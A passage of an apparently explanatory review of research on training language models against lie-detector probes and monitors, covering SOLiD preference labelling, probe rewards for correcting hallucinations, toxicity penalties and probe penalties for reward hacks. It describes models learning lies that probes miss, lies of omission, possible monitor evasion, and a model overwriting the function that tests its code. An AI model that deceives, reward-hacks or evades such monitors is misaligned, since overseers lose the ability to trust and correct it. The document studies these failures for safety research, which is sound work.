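| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

All three detectors lost accuracy, but the control shows that training didn't always cause the loss. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already at chance when the model was instructed to conceal the user's gender, so they can't detect this kind of lie, whether it is prompted or trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe, however, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its losses on the gender organisms. This is the clearest evidence that training aimed only at behaviour can weaken a deception probe, although it comes from one kind of secret and one original model.

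The judge had the highest balanced accuracy on the organisms, at 0.82, but it scored 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies from the two original models. The judge also had an advantage in this test, because every lie came with reasoning that revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning.

Thresholds account for part of the collapse. Cooney and colleagues set them to flag 1% of ordinary responses, where the Apollo probe was little better than guessing on the organisms, although its AUROC of 0.75 was well above chance. They also found that the code released with the original work on this probe calculated the threshold differently from the published description. Correcting the calculation lowered the detection rate on the Roleplaying scenarios from 96% to 73%.

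This failure differs from the one Duan observed, where frozen probes failed but new ones worked. Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes to every organism, and these still did badly. However, the training examples were of the same kinds each time, such as lies about cities told under instruction, and included none of the organism's own lies. Duan's new probes were trained on labelled examples of the property they had to detect. The poor results therefore show that refitting a probe with its old training examples may not be enough, but they don't show that the activations have lost the information, since a probe trained on an organism's own lies might work well.

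We also don't know why the Did-You-Lie probe got worse. Training may have made the denial more like a reflex, leaving less of a lie to detect, despite the checks on belief. All 13 organisms came from two closely related models, and training a model to imitate prompted responses may not resemble how deception would arise in practice. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other methods.

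### Controls without the probe

Suppose a developer trains a model against a deception probe and finds that the probe has stopped working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall because representations drift, even though the bad behaviour persists. The same pattern would appear if the model had learned to evade the probe. To tell drift from evasion, the developer needs a control model trained the same way but without the probe.

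For example, a probe might have an AUROC of 0.95 before training and 0.78 after training against it. If the control ends at 0.84, then 0.11 of the 0.17 drop would have happened without pressure on the probe, and the remaining 0.06 could be due to that pressure. Estimating this difference takes several runs of each kind, because Duan's repeated runs differed by up to 0.024 when only the random seed changed, even after averaging within each run had smoothed out some of the variation.

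When models are adapted through their prompts, with no change to their weights, tests of a probe need to control for prompt length. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under the original prompt, where 1 is perfect, scored between 0.16 and 0.73 after this kind of adaptation. Padding the prompt to the same length degraded the probe in a similar way. Without that comparison, the drop could easily have been attributed to what the model had learned rather than to the length of the prompt.

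When a model is trained against a probe, the control model should be trained on the same data, because the choice of data can matter more than the amount of training. Shire and Kim compared adapters trained for the same number of steps on safety data and on general instructions. With the safety dataset least affected by overlap with their test prompts, the error at the frozen threshold was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large as with general instructions. The damage was greater after 25 steps than after 100 or 400, so a developer can't correct for a shorter control run by scaling up its effect. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments, discussed later, include a useful comparison of this kind, since some of their models learned from a text classifier instead of a probe.

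The developer should also score both models on the same fixed texts. If the model trained against the probe has become more honest, its remaining lies may be subtler than the control's, and the probe could do worse on them even if the model's representations haven't changed. The developer should again compare the detection rate at the original threshold as well as the AUROC.

A claim of evasion requires a larger drop than the control's, but a larger drop doesn't prove evasion. Adding the probe to the training may move the model further from where it started, which may cause more drift. A control that has moved equally far, as measured by KL divergence, would only partly rule this out, because KL doesn't measure changes in activations. The comparison can also miss evasion. If the control's probe has already fallen to chance, as some detectors did on the organisms, there is little room for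 a further drop. The developer would first need a probe that still works after ordinary training, and could then test whether it still works after training against it.

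## Using a lie detector to label training data

A developer can use a deception probe to determine who labels the training data, instead of rewarding the model for low probe scores. Cundy and Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), they report that some models trained this way lied in more than 85% of their answers, while others lied less than before training.

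Preference learning needs someone to judge which of two answers is better. A cheap labeller may prefer a plausible lie to an awkward truth, so that training rewards lying. Having an expert check every answer would prevent this but would cost far too much. SOLiD is meant to reduce that cost by showing the expert only the answers that the probe flags.

### The procedure

1. A trusted labeller marks a small number of answers as truthful or deceptive.
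2. The developer fits a linear probe to these answers. Cundy and Gleave read the activations at the last token, in the middle layer of the original model.
3. The probe scores a much larger set of answers and flags those above a threshold.
4. Flagged answers go to the trusted labeller, who marks down lies. The rest go to a fallible labeller, who prefers a lie to the truth when unaware that it is a lie.
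5. The labellers' scores determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred.
6. The developer trains the model on these preferences.

To test this, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each has a system prompt containing several facts, at least one of them awkward, followed by a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, the model plays the assistant in an entertainment app. According to its system prompt, usage is up 12% and a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies any incident and mentions the rise in usage.

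Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the conversation. This label, like AgentDecept's, doesn't depend on what the model believes. They used 5% of the conversations to fit the probe and set its threshold, 5% for the final test, and the remaining 58,500 for preference learning. They used a fixed rule in place of both labellers, so no human labelled the preference data.

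### What a lie earns

The rule gives an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. It then picks the preferred answer in each pair at random, with probabilities that depend on the two rewards:

P(lie preferred) = e^(reward for lie) / (e^(reward for lie) + e^(reward for truth)).

An undetected lie is therefore preferred to the truth with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 73%, and a detected lie with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e) ≈ 12%. Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, which doesn't follow from their formula. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up study by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

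If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, its true positive rate, then lying earns on average

2 × (1 − *t*) − 1 × *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

Telling the truth always earns 1, so it has the higher expected reward once *t* exceeds one third. A probe that can catch 80% of lies while flagging about 1% of honest answers is well above that threshold. But the calculation assumes that the probe catches the model's lies as often as it catches those in the dataset. A lie that the probe misses earns 2, the highest possible reward, so a model that learns to tell only such lies earns more than an honest one.

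The same arithmetic shows when SOLiD is worth using. Cundy and Gleave compare it with giving the same number of trusted labels to randomly chosen answers. The table assumes 120,000 answers and a probe that catches 80% of lies.

| Share of answers that are lies | Labels to fit the probe | False positive rate | Trusted labels in total | Average reward for lying, SOLiD | Average reward for lying, random checks |
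|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,000 | 1% | 54,600 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1% | 40,680 | −0.40 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 5% | 18,000 | −0.40 | 1.55 |

The last column follows from the paper's formula. Its printed values are lower, but they fall on the same side of 1 in every row. When half the answers are lies, as in DolusChat, random checks would also reward honesty more than lying. SOLiD has a clear advantage only in the last row, where lies are rare and the developer accepts a less accurate probe that needs fewer trusted labels. In the middle row, the developer uses most of the trusted labels to find enough lies to fit the probe.

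### Which models became honest

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared two methods of preference learning: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Wehner and Fritz also used, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a reward model first learns to predict the labellers' preferences, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

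Three of the trained models show the range of outcomes. Each share in the last column is based on 100 prompts. Before this training, the model answered 22% of prompts deceptively.

| Method | Lies caught during labelling | Average reward for a lie in the dataset | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

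In the second row, the average lie in the dataset earned much less than the truth, yet the model lied almost all the time. Nearly all of the model's lies scored below the threshold used in training, so they were not typical of the lies in the dataset.

With GRPO, the change from mostly honest to mostly deceptive models was abrupt. Cundy and Gleave place it at a true positive rate of about 60%, 70% or 75% in different parts of the paper, so the exact point is uncertain. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the probe caught fewer lies, and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

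### Why exploration matters

Both methods learned from the same labelled pairs, but under GRPO the model also generates eight answers to each prompt. If one of them is a lie that the reward model scores highly, similar lies become more common in later batches. Training can then favour the highest-scoring of those lies again, so even a rare kind of undetected lie can spread.

DPO uses only the two answers already in the dataset for each prompt, both written by other models, so the model never learns how its own answers would have scored. It can learn how often the labels favour lies, but a single pair per prompt gives it little chance to learn which lies the probe misses. The labels favour the lie in about 73% of pairs if the probe catches no lies and 12% if it catches them all, so at a true positive rate of 82% they favour it in about 23%. The DPO model in the table lied in 15% of its answers,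 and Cundy and Gleave observe that DPO models' lying rates stay much closer to the share of pairs in which the labels favour the lie than GRPO models' rates do.

They conclude that exploration is the main difference. This is plausible, but DPO and GRPO differ in other ways, including the separate reward model, and no experiment varied exploration alone.

### Why a sensitive probe helps

An undetected lie gets the highest reward at any true positive rate below 100%. GRPO still sometimes produced an honest model, probably because the reward model has to learn about undetected lies from examples. If the probe catches 57% of lies, about 25,000 of the 58,500 pairs contain a lie it missed. If it catches 95%, only about 2,900 do. The reward model then learns to give lies low scores, but has too few examples of missed lies to learn what they have in common.

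Cundy and Gleave tested this with a reward model trained on the true reward for each answer instead of on noisy preferences. This should make it easier to tell undetected lies from detected ones. As expected, GRPO models needed a more sensitive probe to become honest, one with a true positive rate above about 75% instead of 60%.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, but deception in the trained model rose from about 25% to 90%. GRPO may turn a small weakness in the reward model into a large change in behaviour, because it keeps training on whatever scores well.

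If this account is right, the honest models were honest partly because the reward model had learned the labelling rule poorly. A reward model that learned more from the same data could also learn the exceptions.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty also kept GRPO models honest. When the probe caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised the penalty's weight, β. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at very low values the answers all followed much the same template. When the probe caught about 91% of lies, β mattered much less. Varying β made no significant difference to DPO, where deception stayed below 10% in those runs.

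The reference model in these runs was a copy fine-tuned on the preferred answers, and it still told the truth most of the time. The penalty therefore pushed training away from producing a model that usually lies. It would not do this if the reference model were itself deceptive.

Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the penalty β during training so that models of different sizes ended up about equally far from their reference models, at a KL divergence of 0.15. When they repeated the Llama runs with a fixed β, the divergence varied but the rates of undetected deception were almost the same, so the exact size of the penalty may matter little within a moderate range. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models now use increasingly weak penalties.

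### A change in the text

In SOLiD, the probe is always applied to the original model's activations, both during labelling and when Cundy and Gleave score the trained model's answers. So when the probe misses a lie by the trained model, the decoupling comes from an output change, meaning that the model has written a different kind of lie. The reward model is also fixed while the language model trains on it, so the bound on proxy rewards applies in principle, and training does not reward the language model for changing its own activations.

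Some agreement between probe and behaviour remained even in the model that lied 93% of the time. Its lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms. As with the frozen probes that Shire and Kim tested, part of the failure came from the threshold rather than from how the probe ranked the answers.

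Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether reading the original model's activations had made their results look better than they were. For Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they fitted a new probe to the trained model's activations and measured undetected deception again. At every true positive rate, the two probes' results differed by no more than the variation between runs. So the trained model did not encode the lies in a way that the new probe could easily read. But like the refitted probes in Cooney and colleagues' study, the new probe had not learned from the trained model's own lies.

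Training also made the behavioural score less reliable. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same answers with two prompts. Cundy and Gleave's prompt allows only two verdicts, truthful or deceptive. The other adds a category for ambiguous answers and counts omitting important details as deception.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Deceptive, two verdicts | Deceptive, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% |
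| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74.0% |

The older and newer judge prompts gave results 6.5 percentage points apart on the original model and 16.5 apart on the final one, which had been trained with a probe that caught 70% of lies. A human labelled the 33 disputed answers from the final model and agreed with the newer prompt on 28. The training had favoured lies of omission, which the older prompt tends to label as truthful. Cundy and Gleave's figures for deceptive models may therefore be too low, and a developer who relied on the older prompt would have underestimated how much training had changed the model.

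### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They trained them with a variant of GRPO and measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that are deceptive and that the probe does not flag.

With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. The 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single run, but the downward trend remains statistically significant without it whenever the probe caught at least 80% of lies. For Qwen, the trend is clear when the probe caught 90% or 99% of lies, but not when it caught 70% or fewer.

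"Undetected" lies are those the detector missed at a strict threshold of 0.999. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested all the trained models at that threshold, whatever threshold they had used for labelling, to make the runs comparable. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector caught only about 80% of the lies in the dataset at 0.999. Some of the lies counted in the 34% and 14% figures would probably have been flagged at the threshold used in labelling.

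The improvement with model size is unlikely to come mainly from better probes. Probes were more accurate in larger models, but each comparison holds the true positive rate fixed, so greater accuracy mostly means fewer false alarms. Under standard SOLiD, a false alarm costs money but leaves the reward for an honest answer at 1.

A better explanation is that larger models lied less to begin with. Before training, the deception rate was around 80% for the smallest models and below 20% for the largest. A statistical analysis of the runs linked undetected deception in the final model to how much the reference model already deceived and how much higher the reward model scored undetected lies than honest answers. The two effects were similar in size in most sets of runs. The analysis is observational, so some other consequence of model size could explain both links.

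The results partly supported the concern about better reward models. When the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies. When it caught more, there was no significant trend. Larger models still ended up more honest overall, apparently because they started out more honest and this outweighed the reward model's preference. This pattern might not hold for a large model that was deceptive before training.

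### Moving the detector to new data

In these experiments, the probe was trained on the same kind of conversation that it later labelled. A developer may have no labelled lies for a new task and may need to use a probe trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. MASK puts a model under pressure to say something false, for instance as a company's spokesperson. TrueFalseFacts consists of 612 simple statements, half of them true. The table shows how many honest DolusChat answers each probe flagged when it caught 90% of the lies.

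| Probe fitted to | Honest answers flagged, Llama | Honest answers flagged, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not reported |

The training set contained about 55,000 honest answers. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector would send roughly 165 of them to the trusted labeller, while at 67% it would send about 37,000. At the higher rate, the developer would be paying for expert labels on most of the data, which SOLiD was supposed to avoid.

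As long as the transferred probes caught enough of the lies, training with them led to about as much undetected deception as training with the DolusChat probe, particularly for larger models and at true positive rates of 90% or more. But a developer has to choose a threshold to reach such a rate, and the rates in this comparison were measured with DolusChat's own labels. Without labels for the new task, the developer would not know how many lies the probe was missing.

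A probe can also transfer badly between different sets of answers to the same questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to DolusChat's questions. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on these on-policy answers but fitted the probe to the original off-policy ones, the probe flagged more than half of the honest answers at high true positive rates. Using on-policy answers for both the model and the probe reduced the false positives. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this kept them about as low as in the original set-up, up to a true positive rate of 90%.

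### Doing without the trusted labeller

SOLiD-Defer is a cheaper version that uses trusted labels only to fit the probe. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not the answer is a lie. In the first row of the cost table above, it would need 6,000 trusted labels instead of 54,600.

False alarms now affect training. If the probe flags a share *f* of honest answers, telling the truth earns 1 − 2*f* on average instead of 1. It pays better than lying when

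1 − 2*f* > 2 − 3*t*, or *t* > (1 + 2*f*)/3.

With no false alarms, the condition is the same as before. If the probe flags half the honest answers, it has to catch more than two thirds of the lies.

Cundy and Gleave found that SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as SOLiD until the probe caught more than 90% of lies. Above that rate, deception began to rise again, and one model trained with a 95% detection rate lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the probe's false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the probe. In the extreme case where a probe catches every lie but also flags many honest answers, the best strategy is to tell the truth in a form the probe does not flag.

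Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise. Both versions ended with roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception once the probe caught at least 90% of lies. The result held even with a MASK probe that caught 99% of lies and flagged about half of the honest answers. The condition above may explain this, because at those rates honesty still earns much more than lying (0 against an average of −0.97). Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which they didn't test. The probe may flag plainly honest answers less often than borderline ones, which would push the model towards plain honesty.

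### Lies that nobody asked for

The Llama models wrote most of the deceptive answers in the on-policy data in response to prompts telling them to deceive. In the test set, the 8-billion-parameter model told 271 of its 2,979 lies without such an instruction, and the 70-billion-parameter model told 122 of its 2,928. The probes rarely detected these uninstructed lies.

| Share of pairs in which the lie scored above the honest answer | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
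|---|---|---|
| Unprompted lies, probe fitted to on-policy answers | 61% | 72% |
| Unprompted lies, probe fitted to the original dataset | 54% | 53% |

At the threshold in use, the probe flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's, compared with 90% to 100% of lies told under instruction. If a training set contained only unprompted lies, *t* would be far below one third, and the average reward would be between 1.7 and 1.9 for lying and 1 for telling the truth.

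Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the unprompted lies are subtle. Some reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer does, so a language model may be wrong to judge them deceptive. Even so, a true positive rate measured on blatant lies is weak evidence of how well SOLiD would work on lies a model tells unprompted.

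DolusChat is also an unusually easy setting for a lie detector because the system prompt always contains the fact that the lie conceals, so anyone who reads the whole conversation can check the answer against it. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect text-only monitors to do better than probes here. The fallible labeller misses these lies only because it is simulated with a rule that makes it miss them. Every pair also contains one truthful and one deceptive answer, whereas in real preference data both answers may be honest and differ only in quality.

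The experiments therefore show how a detector with a given accuracy affects training, and a detector that reads only text might have much the same effect. They don't test whether a probe could be that accurate when the model conceals information that isn't in the conversation.

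## Using probe scores as rewards or penalties

In SOLiD, the probe only decides who labels an answer. A developer can also put the probe's score directly into the training objective, rewarding responses that score well or penalising those that score badly. In the two main experiments of this kind, the probes kept working fairly well, even though this use seems more likely to ruin a probe than SOLiD's. Both experiments are limited, and how well a probe keeps working depends a good deal on how the score enters the training.

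Developers who train a model on probe scores must choose whether to differentiate through the probe. A linear probe is a simple formula, so they can calculate how each of the model's weights would have to change to lower the score, and train the model on that gradient. This directly optimises the activations to lower the score, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses only the score, with no information about which activations produced it.

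### Rewarding corrections of false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Checking a long answer for hallucinations takes a lot of work because someone has to look up every claim. Prasad and colleagues trained probes to predict the results of these checks and then used the probes to train Gemma-3-12B.

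1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions, from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology and law.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picks out the claims that can be checked, searches the web and labels each claim as supported or hallucinated.
3. Two monitoring probes learn from these labels. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.
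4. When that probability is high, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate context. It decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable response.
5. Two reward probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate the probability that the response deals with the error properly. They learned this from Gemini's verdicts on earlier responses.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

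The full reward is the probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. The original Gemma assigns those two scores by reading the text. The monitoring probes determine which claims Gemma has to reconsider, but their scores are not part of the reward.

After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The 58 percentage points have three sources.

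| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections left in the answer lead to fewer false claims later in it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims already made | 13 |

A developer who used the trained model without any probes would keep only the first 10 points. The 35 points depend on the monitoring probes running while the model writes, and much of this effect doesn't require training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 30% when the original Gemma worked with the same monitoring probes and its own corrections stayed in the text. The headline figure also depends partly on extra computation, since the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim and the reward probes help to choose one. Without this step, the reduction was slightly smaller.

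A model could also hallucinate less by making fewer claims. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6). With corrections left in the text, the number fell to 59.1, so making fewer claims could explain at most a small part of the effect.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results. The results would therefore have exposed a wrong correction that only the reward probe accepted, but not one that Gemini accepted too. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern.

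Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The probes were also better at choosing among Gemma's responses than Gemma was when it rated them from 1 to 10. With 256 responses to choose from, the probes' choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written ratings didn't reflect.

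### Reading a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model can increase its reward only by changing what it writes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this design to train a model that generates tasks, and gives the same reason for it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits probes to a frozen judge model and rewards an answer according to the probability that it meets each criterion in a marking scheme. Labelling 500 responses for its reward probe cost about $2.43.

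A probe that classifies held-out examples well can still be a poor reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* points out that such a probe may give nearly the same score to everything the current model writes. The rewards then provide almost no training signal.

SOLiD's probes also read the original model, yet some models learned to tell lies that the probes missed. This difference in results may come from what else the training rewarded. In SOLiD, an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth. The reward in *Features as Rewards* does not favour false claims in themselves. The model could gain reward from one only if a probe wrongly scored it as a good correction, and a real correction would be rewarded just as much.

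Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes worked on the trained model's activations. The probes helped choose the best of 32 responses for each flagged claim, using the frozen copy's activations in one test and the trained model's in the other. The share of claims successfully corrected or retracted was essentially the same in both. A developer could therefore drop the frozen copy after training, which would halve the memory needed for the models.

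This result comes from one training run, and it shows only that the probes still ranked responses well enough to pick good ones. The test would not reveal a shift in all the scores, such as the shifts that changed false positive rates in Shire and Kim's tests. The trained model may also have changed too little for the test to be demanding. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* excluded several models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to those of their base models (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), which made it unsurprising that the probes still worked. Goodfire's model was trained differently, but it also resembled its original in most respects. Its benchmark scores hardly changed, and Gemini rated its answers better than the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons.

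The monitoring probes also had to work on the trained model's activations. At a threshold of 0.7, which nobody had tuned for this test, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations (precision), and they caught 56% of all hallucinations (recall). Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected only 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. A lower threshold would have raised its recall, so the low recall isn't evidence that training damaged the probe. The final test was also harder because another probe had to find the claims, whereas Gemini had marked them in the validation data.

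Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, though they add that further optimisation could change this. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, and the run ended at 360, so the experiment provides little evidence about much longer training.

### Ranking responses and penalising activations

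Wehner and Fritz used probes in two ways to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic. They chose a version without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gives toxic responses.

In the first method, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A scorer picked the least toxic response as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. The scorer was a text classifier in one version, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in a third. The probes scored the responses before training began, so the model could not affect its scores by changing its activations.

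The second method was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments with a probe penalty. Training minimised

(error in predicting the text) + λ × (probe's toxicity score),

with λ set to 1. The idea was that a model might learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic itself. Here the gradient passed through the probe into the model's weights, while the probe stayed fixed. The training text was fixed too, so the model could not reduce the penalty by writing something less toxic. It could only change how it represented the comments. This resembles the adversarial removal of race from tweets, except that the adversary there kept learning.

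| Training | Toxicity rate | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
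| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The toxicity rate before training was 0.23 in the DPO experiments and 0.22 in the fine-tuning ones.

The penalty caused little damage to the probes, but it barely reduced toxicity. Fine-tuning on toxic comments made the model more toxic, and the penalty lowered the final rate of toxic responses from 0.38 to 0.35, a difference of three responses out of 100. In preliminary runs with ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 brought no steady improvement.

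The AUROC of the probe used in the penalty was about 0.03 lower than with fine-tuning alone, and new probes worked as well as before. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless texts alike and left their order mostly unchanged. If so, the developer would have to set a new threshold.

### Why the text classifier did more damage

The DPO results are more surprising because retrained probes did better after training with one probe (0.926) than after training with the text classifier (0.770), which put no pressure on any probe. The classifier-trained model is a control for drift, and evasion should have made retrained probes do worse on the probe-trained model than on the control.

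Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning with a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects, because the model needs them to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. This is hard to reconcile with how DPO works. In all three versions, the model learns from pairs of texts, and the probe's score never enters the training objective. The probe could influence the features only through its choice of pairs, and the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

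Another possible explanation is that the behavioural score was wrong, rather than the probes. The same classifier chose the training pairs and decided which test responses counted as toxic. A model trained on its preferences might learn to write toxic responses that the classifier misses, and a probe that correctly flagged them would then be marked wrong.

The retrained probes may also have had too few toxic examples. When 11% of responses are toxic, a sample of 500 contains about 55 toxic ones, roughly half as many as before training. The retrained probes scored 0.770 on the classifier-trained model, while the older held-out probes scored 0.866. Both kinds are linear and read the same layer, so a linear probe can still score at least 0.866 on these activations, but retraining did not produce one.

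The difference between 0.770 and 0.926 could be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz trained each model once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 responses, a standard approximation gives standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.05, so the gap of 0.156 is 1.6 times its standard error. The gap to the ten-probe result is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is harder to attribute to chance, but this calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The experiment gives some reason to think that preference learning with a probe does not necessarily ruin the probe, but it is too small to show that using a probe protects it.

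Wehner and Fritz also note that they can't tell whether the training removed whatever causes the model's toxic responses or only stopped it from writing them. They chose toxicity because it is easy to see in the text, which makes it convenient for a first test, but for the same reason a developer has little need for a probe to detect it.

### Penalising reward hacks

*Steering RL Training*, a forum post from 2025, tests a case in which training rewards the bad behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grading flaw that let the model's code replace the function that tested it. The original model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without a safeguard, the model learned to exploit the flaw within about 100 steps, and the resulting models cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems.

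The researchers then added monitors and used their outputs in two ways. A penalty cancelled the reward for a correct solution if the monitor flagged the response. Screening removed flagged responses from the training update. The researchers ran each combination three times, and no gradient passed through the probe.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.99 at the start. During training with the penalty, it classified only 80% of responses correctly, but none of the three models learned to cheat. A comparison monitor used the true labels with 10% of them flipped, making it 90% accurate. With this monitor, one of three models learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. Screening with the probe also failed in one of three runs.

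The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of cheating before it succeeds. A simpler explanation is that the two monitors made different mistakes. Each run with the probe penalty produced at most three successful hacks among about 51,000 responses, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The monitor with flipped labels also missed a tenth of the hacks, and training can reinforce hacks that a monitor misses.

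The rewards show why even a few missed hacks matter. A hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, and an ordinary wrong answer also earns 0.5. If the monitor catches a share *t* of hacks, cheating earns on average

0.5*t* + 3.5(1 − *t*) = 3.5 − 3*t*.

At *t* = 90%, cheating earns an average reward of 0.8, and it earns more than a wrong answer at any detection rate below 100%. The post proposes raising the penalty from 3 to 4, which changes the average to 3.5 − 4*t*. Cheating would then earn less than a wrong answer once the monitor catches more than 75% of hacks. However, false alarms would also be penalised more heavily, and the model might learn to avoid good code that happens to resemble a hack.

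Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge gave a similar result. The judge was right about only half of the responses during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using its judgements as a penalty still offered some protection, although the model being trained learned less programming than with the probe. When the judge was used for screening instead, two of three models learned to cheat.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models had learned to evade the monitors. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points in runs that ended in cheating and changed little in the others. Evasion could explain the drop, but so could an increase in hacks, which the monitor recognises less reliably than honest code. The researchers acknowledge that too few runs ended in cheating to tell whether the models had learned evasion.

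These results cover one small model and one flaw, and they come from a forum post rather than a peer-reviewed paper, though the code is public. The researchers warn that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion, which is another reason to be cautious about the toxicity results. The original tests in this task also provide a reliable check without a probe, because they reveal every hack. Deception often has no such check, so it would be much harder to find out whether a probe still worked after training.

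### Should developers train on interpretability tools?

Many AI safety researchers think developers should use interpretability tools only to test the finished model, and some call using them in training "the most forbidden technique". A low deception score is much less ambiguous if the detector had no influence on training.

Training a model on a test for deception can make the test less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and a test flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to 2.6%. If training on the test means that it now flags only 10% of deceptive models, a pass leaves the chance at 19%. To get back to 2.6%, the training would have to reduce the chance of deception from 20% to about 3% before the test. Training on the test can therefore be worthwhile, but it has to make the model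 much less likely to be deceptive to make up for the weaker test.

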